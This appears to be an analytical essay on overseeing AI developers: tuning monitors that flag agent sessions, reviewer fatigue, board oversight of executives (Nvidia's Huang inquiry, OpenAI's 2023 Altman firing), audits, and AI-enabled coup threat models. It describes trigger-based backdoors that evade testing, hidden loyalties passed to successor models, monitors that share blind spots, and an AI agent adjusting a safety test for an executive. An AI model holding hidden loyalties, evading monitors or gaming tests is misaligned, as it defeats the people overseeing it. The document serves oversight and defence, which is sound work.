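The company could instead lower the monitor's threshold for flagging sensitive sessions and raise it for the others, so that it flags 1% of the first group and about 0.05% of the second. Reviewers would then get about 500 flags from each group, and the same total as before. Assume that one session in 100,000 is harmful in both groups, and that missing one costs $100,000 in the sensitive group and $1,000 in the other. Assume also that the monitor catches 50% of harmful sessions when it flags 0.05% of all sessions in a group, 60% when it flags 0.1%, and 85% when it flags 1%.

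| Each day | Same threshold for all | Thresholds set by access |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive sessions flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Ordinary sessions flagged | 950 | 500 |
| Harmful sensitive sessions missed | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Harmful ordinary sessions missed | 3.8 | 4.75 |
| Damage from missed sessions | $23,800 | $12,250 |

Setting thresholds by access roughly halves the damage without extra reviewers, even though the company misses more harmful sessions overall. With these catch rates, it reduces total damage whenever a harmful sensitive session does at least about eight times as much damage as a harmful ordinary one. The ratio is probably far higher for an agent that can access the model's weights.

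This arrangement takes up human attention. When the monitor flags 50 sensitive sessions a day, about one in 170 is harmful. When it flags 500 a day, about one in 1,200 is. Someone who reads only those flags might go more than three weeks without seeing a real case. Axelsson's industrial operators stopped trusting alarms that were right far more often than that.

Reviewers also make mistakes when real problems are common. In spring 2026 Anthropic checked the tasks its models practise on during training and flagged more than 10% as faulty in some way. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

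Another model can reduce the number of flagged cases before people review them. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first stage picked out 9.2 million. At 50 a day, one person would have needed more than 700 years to read them. Claude read them and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In the 20-reviewer example, a second model that cut 1,000 flags to 100 would give people about an hour and a half for each. But if both models share a blind spot, the second will always discard the same cases that a tired reviewer would have missed.

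False alarms do less harm to a model than to a person. If the monitor wrongly interrupts an agent, the engineer has to restart the task, but nobody has accused a colleague of spying. Still, if the company stopped all 500 sensitive sessions flagged each day and each stop took up 15 minutes of an engineer's time, it would lose 125 hours of work a day, or the working days of about 16 people. It makes more sense to stop an agent automatically only before irreversible actions, and to let other flagged sessions continue until someone has read the flag.

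To keep reviewers alert, the company could mix the sensitive and ordinary flags together and add 20 planted sessions a day, about one for each reviewer. Roughly one flag in 40 would then contain something a reviewer should catch. The company would also learn within a few weeks which reviewers were closing flags without reading them.

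## Who can watch the people at the top?

If a reviewer closes flags without reading them, a manager can find out and step in. The manager probably reports to the head of security, who often reports to the chief executive or to someone who does. Monitoring gets weaker further up this chain, because the people who would have to act on an alert are more likely to owe their jobs to the person it concerns.

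Suppose three people, starting with the analyst who first sees an alert, must each pass it on before anyone acts on it. If the alert concerns an engineer and each person passes it on 95% of the time, about 86% get through. If it concerns the chief executive and each person passes it on only half the time, about 13% get through. Letting the analyst write directly to an independent director would raise this to 50% without any extra monitoring. Weak reporting about leaders can be expensive, because owners and executives commit a minority of known frauds but cause by far the largest typical losses.

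### Jensen Huang and Nvidia's board

In November 2026, Nvidia's board had to investigate Jensen Huang, the chief executive and co-founder who had led the company for more than 30 years. Nvidia designs chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. It is not a frontier developer, and nobody has accused Huang of taking model weights, but frontier developers depend on their founders much as Nvidia depends on him.

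The investigation followed news reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, an unrelated executive at a company called Megaspeed. In Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, an email to staff on 8 November, he admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He named nobody, admitted nothing about secrets or security, and promised to cooperate with the investigation. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), Wired reported that he had denied to the board any impropriety in his relationship with Alice Huang.

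US officials allege much more about her than about Jensen Huang. Ma relays reports that the officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, and that surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Nobody has publicly proved that she worked for Chinese intelligence, that she obtained any secrets from Huang, or that he suspected her of spying. President Trump said that the FBI was investigating the ties between them (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*, 2026). He later said that, according to the attorney general, officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026).

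The board changed its position several times in just over two weeks.

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | The board opens an investigation and expresses confidence in Huang |
| 10 | The independent directors hire a former federal prosecutor, Joon Kim, to run it |
| 12 | Huang resigns, and the board appoints an interim chief executive and its first ever chair |
| 17 | The chair tells investors that Nvidia does not intend to bring Huang back |
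| 23 | The board votes unanimously to reinstate him while the investigation continues |

Intelligence agencies had raised alarms about the relationship while Huang still had access to Trump and senior officials, according to Ma. Nvidia cited only "recent reporting" when it announced its investigation. If nobody had told Nvidia's directors about the agencies' concerns, then nobody who knew of those concerns had power over Huang's job. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that some executives complain that government help against foreign spies is often one-sided.

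The directors also announced on the first day that they had no reason to believe anyone had compromised Nvidia's secrets. They may have been right, but the investigation they had commissioned to find out had only just begun. An employee with evidence against Jensen Huang would have had to take it to people who had already declared their confidence in him. *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the board had no chair at that point and the company had no compliance chief.

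By 12 November the board was preparing to remove Huang, CBS News reports. It then came under pressure to keep him. *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) describes a fall of more than $2.5 trillion in Nvidia's market value from its peak, a petition with over 180,000 signatures, and the lack of an obvious successor. Trump phoned into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). According to a New York Times account relayed by Newsroom America, Vice-President JD Vance worked to secure assurances the board needed that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that Huang did not face criminal charges.

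Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with Huang's candour after a series of meetings, and were confident, based on input from senior levels of government, that his return posed no national security risk. They did not name the officials or describe the evidence. One governance expert accused the board of a "lack of courage" (CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026)). That is a little harsh, because a board can't gather intelligence itself and has to ask the government whether somebody works for a foreign state. But the president had been campaigning for Huang's return, so outsiders can't tell whether his administration based its assurance on intelligence or on what he wanted.

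The board did make two changes that would help with the next such case. It set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls, and it began looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee.

### What a security team can do about its own boss

More monitoring of Huang's work accounts might have revealed little. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative quoted by Ma, says an approach to an executive may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, and requests to meet influential colleagues. A company's logs would record almost none of this. A friend or an assistant might notice it, but by the time a security professional raises concerns, O'Neill says, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and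 unwilling to listen".

A security team can warn its chief executive repeatedly, but it has no authority to overrule them. Tuddenham (2026) argues in *Bodyguards aren't enough* that chief executives need counterintelligence training. Training should help those who want to be careful, but it doesn't give anyone else the power to intervene.

A board can supply some of that power without anyone reading an executive's private messages. It can require executives to report close contacts who do business with the company or have ties to a foreign state to a security officer who answers to the board. The officer needs to know that the contact exists and what business it involves, but not whether it is romantic. If something looks wrong, the board could suspend the executive's access to certain plans and meetings while it investigates. If its only options were full confidence and dismissal, it would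 probably wait too long and then act too suddenly.

### Leaders who no longer need their staff

A chief executive who wants to misuse a company's models usually needs engineers to run the jobs, and any of them can refuse, resign or call a regulator. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that capable AI could remove this obstacle. They focus mainly on how a small group could seize control of a country. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and coups have failed because those people refused. If AI systems could do the same work and obeyed whoever controlled them, that check would disappear.

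Part of the danger is that a developer's leaders can use its newest model before anyone outside the company. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, that model could be far ahead of anything available to the public or the government. The leaders could then assign thousands of copies to plan strategy, break into computer systems or design weapons, and nobody outside the company would be able to match them.

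Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that someone with control over training could give a model a hidden loyalty to one person, while it behaved normally for everyone else. If an army or a ministry later relied on the model, that person would have agents inside it. If the model helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, so a few people could influence later generations by tampering with one.

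A model can be trained to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Ordinary testing could also miss a hidden loyalty that depends on a trigger. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including that phrase. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could build a model with a sophisticated hidden loyalty, because serving a person's interests across many situations is much harder than reacting to a date.

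The argument about coups depends on conditions that may not be met. AI would have to be able to replace or persuade soldiers and officials, and the group using it would need a large lead, because several developers with models of similar strength could check each other. But a leader could do serious damage inside a company with much less capable AI and a much smaller lead. An executive who wanted a better safety result might once have had to pressure three engineers, but could instead ask one AI agent to adjust the test.

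The paper's remedies are meant to restore the need for other people's cooperation. Developers would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including the company's own leaders. They would protect training against secret changes and let outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties. They would disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and share access to the most dangerous capabilities among several independent groups. Governments would make such measures a condition of buying AI, and would avoid putting all military systems under one person's control.

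These proposals combine monitoring leaders with monitoring the models that act on their orders. If a reviewer reads only the model's actions, an agent carrying out an executive's improper order may look like it is doing its job, and the order may not appear at all in the executive's emails. A useful record includes what the executive asked, what the model did, and how much computing power it used. Developers already keep transcripts of much of their agents' work, so they would mostly need to decide who reads the ones that start with a leader's order.

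That record could be limited to an executive's use of models with reduced safeguards, unusually large jobs, and instructions that change what a model learns to value or what its monitors look for. The same rule would apply to an engineer who did these things, so an executive couldn't avoid it by having an assistant do them.

Suppose 30 people can use such models and each starts 40 sessions a day. If software flags 1% of the 1,200 sessions, one reviewer would get 12 flags a day and could spend 40 minutes on each. The company can easily afford the reviewer, but it will have more trouble finding one whom executives cannot dismiss and keeping the records where executives cannot have them deleted. The software that flags sessions also shouldn't be another copy of the model it is checking, since the two would share any hidden loyalty.

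### Five possible watchers

No one is well placed in every respect to read such a record and act on it. The table compares the main candidates.

| Watcher | Independence from the leaders | Knowledge | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Varies; the chief executive often sits on it | Mostly what executives tell it | Can dismiss the chief executive |
| Trust that elects directors | Stronger if trustees own no shares | Usually less than the board's | Works through the directors it elects |
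| Security chief who reports to the board | Partial; works with the leaders every day | Detailed and current | Can restrict access if the board agrees |
| Outside auditors | Partial if the company pays them | As deep as their access | Can publish findings or refuse approval |
| Government | Independent of the company, but not of politics | Good on foreign spies, weaker on code | Can investigate, prosecute or cancel contracts |

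A board may be unable to make its dismissal of a chief executive last, even though dismissal looks like the strongest power in the table. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board controlled the company and had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. But more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

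The directors had given the public almost no evidence for their decision, which made it easy for employees to see it as a mistake. One director, Helen Toner, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI later hired, concluded that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require dismissal. It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry or letting him respond, and that concerns about product safety were not the reason for the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the report.

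A better-informed board might have chosen differently, or made the same choice and survived. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information will struggle to prove that the information was false. They need their own staff to check the records, and a successor prepared to take over if the chief executive turns out to be bad. Nvidia's directors named an interim leader within hours, but according to Scribner, some people worried that she lacked Huang's technological prowess.

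Anthropic's structure is meant to protect the people who choose the board from pressure of this kind. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) reports what the company disclosed when it filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders therefore have almost no control, and a collapse in the share price would not by itself let them force a chief executive out or back in.

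This makes the trust important, because it is the main body outside the founders' group with formal power over who runs the company. Trustees without stock have less reason to overlook a problem until after a share sale. But they can only use their power by choosing directors, who still have to find out what is going on. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the trust's independence depends partly on who has to agree to an amendment. Anthropic's staff can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

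The founders could check each other, but they have worked together for years and two of them are siblings. Their voting control ends once fewer than three of them have been in the holding company for 90 days. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their financial stake in the company's success but not their control over it.

A security chief who reports to the board would know far more than any trustee. The chief can see the logs, talk to the engineers and tell an odd request from a dangerous one. But directors may meet only a few times a year, while the chief works with the executives every day and may need their help to get a budget. Reporting to the board works better if only the board can dismiss the chief, cut their pay or reduce their team.

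### Auditors from outside

In finance, outside accountants check what executives tell shareholders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for AI developers. Auditors would get confidential access to a developer's systems, check its safety and security claims against what they find, and publish their conclusions. They would audit the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, because a leader's bad decision won't show up in a test of a finished model.

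The most useful part of the proposal for checking leaders is its list of what auditors could see. The list includes training processes, records of the company's decisions and its allocation of computing power, and interviews with staff. With these, an auditor could notice that an executive had reserved a large amount of computing power for a project nobody could explain.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Level one is about the best the industry does now, and they recommend level two as a near-term goal for leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level four. Levels three and four are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. So an audit in the next few years can catch leaders who are careless, and perhaps those who are dishonest but clumsy, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about an executive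 who controls what the auditors see.

The auditors' independence is another problem. METR could publish its review of Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. They also want a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would share full reports with boards and executives, which is sensible for most findings, but a finding about an executive should go to the independent directors first.

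Regular audits can also miss sudden changes, such as a chief executive removing a safeguard the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues propose automatic monitoring between audits and fresh reviews after major events. A company could treat any change to its leaders' access, or to the rules for monitoring them, as a major event.

### What could go wrong with the watchers

Records about leaders would be worth stealing. Nvidia's market value moved by trillions of dollars on news about one man, so a clerk who saw an alert about a chief executive could make a fortune by trading on it. The records might also give someone leverage, as J. Edgar Hoover's files on politicians did. Keeping the group of readers small would limit the risk of a leak while still making it likely that someone acts on a real warning. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking each year and a 30% chance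 of acting on a real warning, independently of the others. With five readers, there is an 83% chance that at least one acts and about a 5% chance of a leak. With 50 readers, somebody would almost certainly act, but the chance of a leak would rise to about 39%.

Governments could misuse the records for political ends. An administration might threaten an executive who criticised it with an investigation, or clear one it liked. Officials also have their own plans for powerful AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider heads of state as well as company leaders among the people who could use AI to take power, so giving a government exclusive access to a model or to a developer's logs could create the same risk within the government. The government should get specific evidence through a legal process, and courts and legislators should be able to examine how it uses that evidence. When it thinks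 a foreign intelligence service has targeted a company's chief executive, it could also warn the company's independent directors as well as the White House.

Capture is less dramatic and probably more common. Directors may come to admire a successful founder, auditors may want the contract again next year, and officials may depend on the company's models for their work. Any of them could start giving the leaders the benefit of the doubt without taking a bribe. Fixed terms and regular changes of auditor would help, though a newcomer needs months to learn what is normal at a complicated company.

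Whoever watches the leaders also becomes one of the company's most privileged insiders, and adding another watcher above them only creates another person who needs watching. It makes more sense for watchers to check each other. The security chief could be required to get a second signature from someone the board appoints before reading the leaders' records. An outside auditor could review a log of every search, and the auditor could answer to the body that accredits it.

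People in such an arrangement can still grow lazy or become friends, so the company should test the arrangement. Once a year, on a date known to one independent director, the chief executive could ask an internal model for something the rules forbid, such as hiding a harmless file from the auditors. The director would then time how long the rest of the board took to hear about it.
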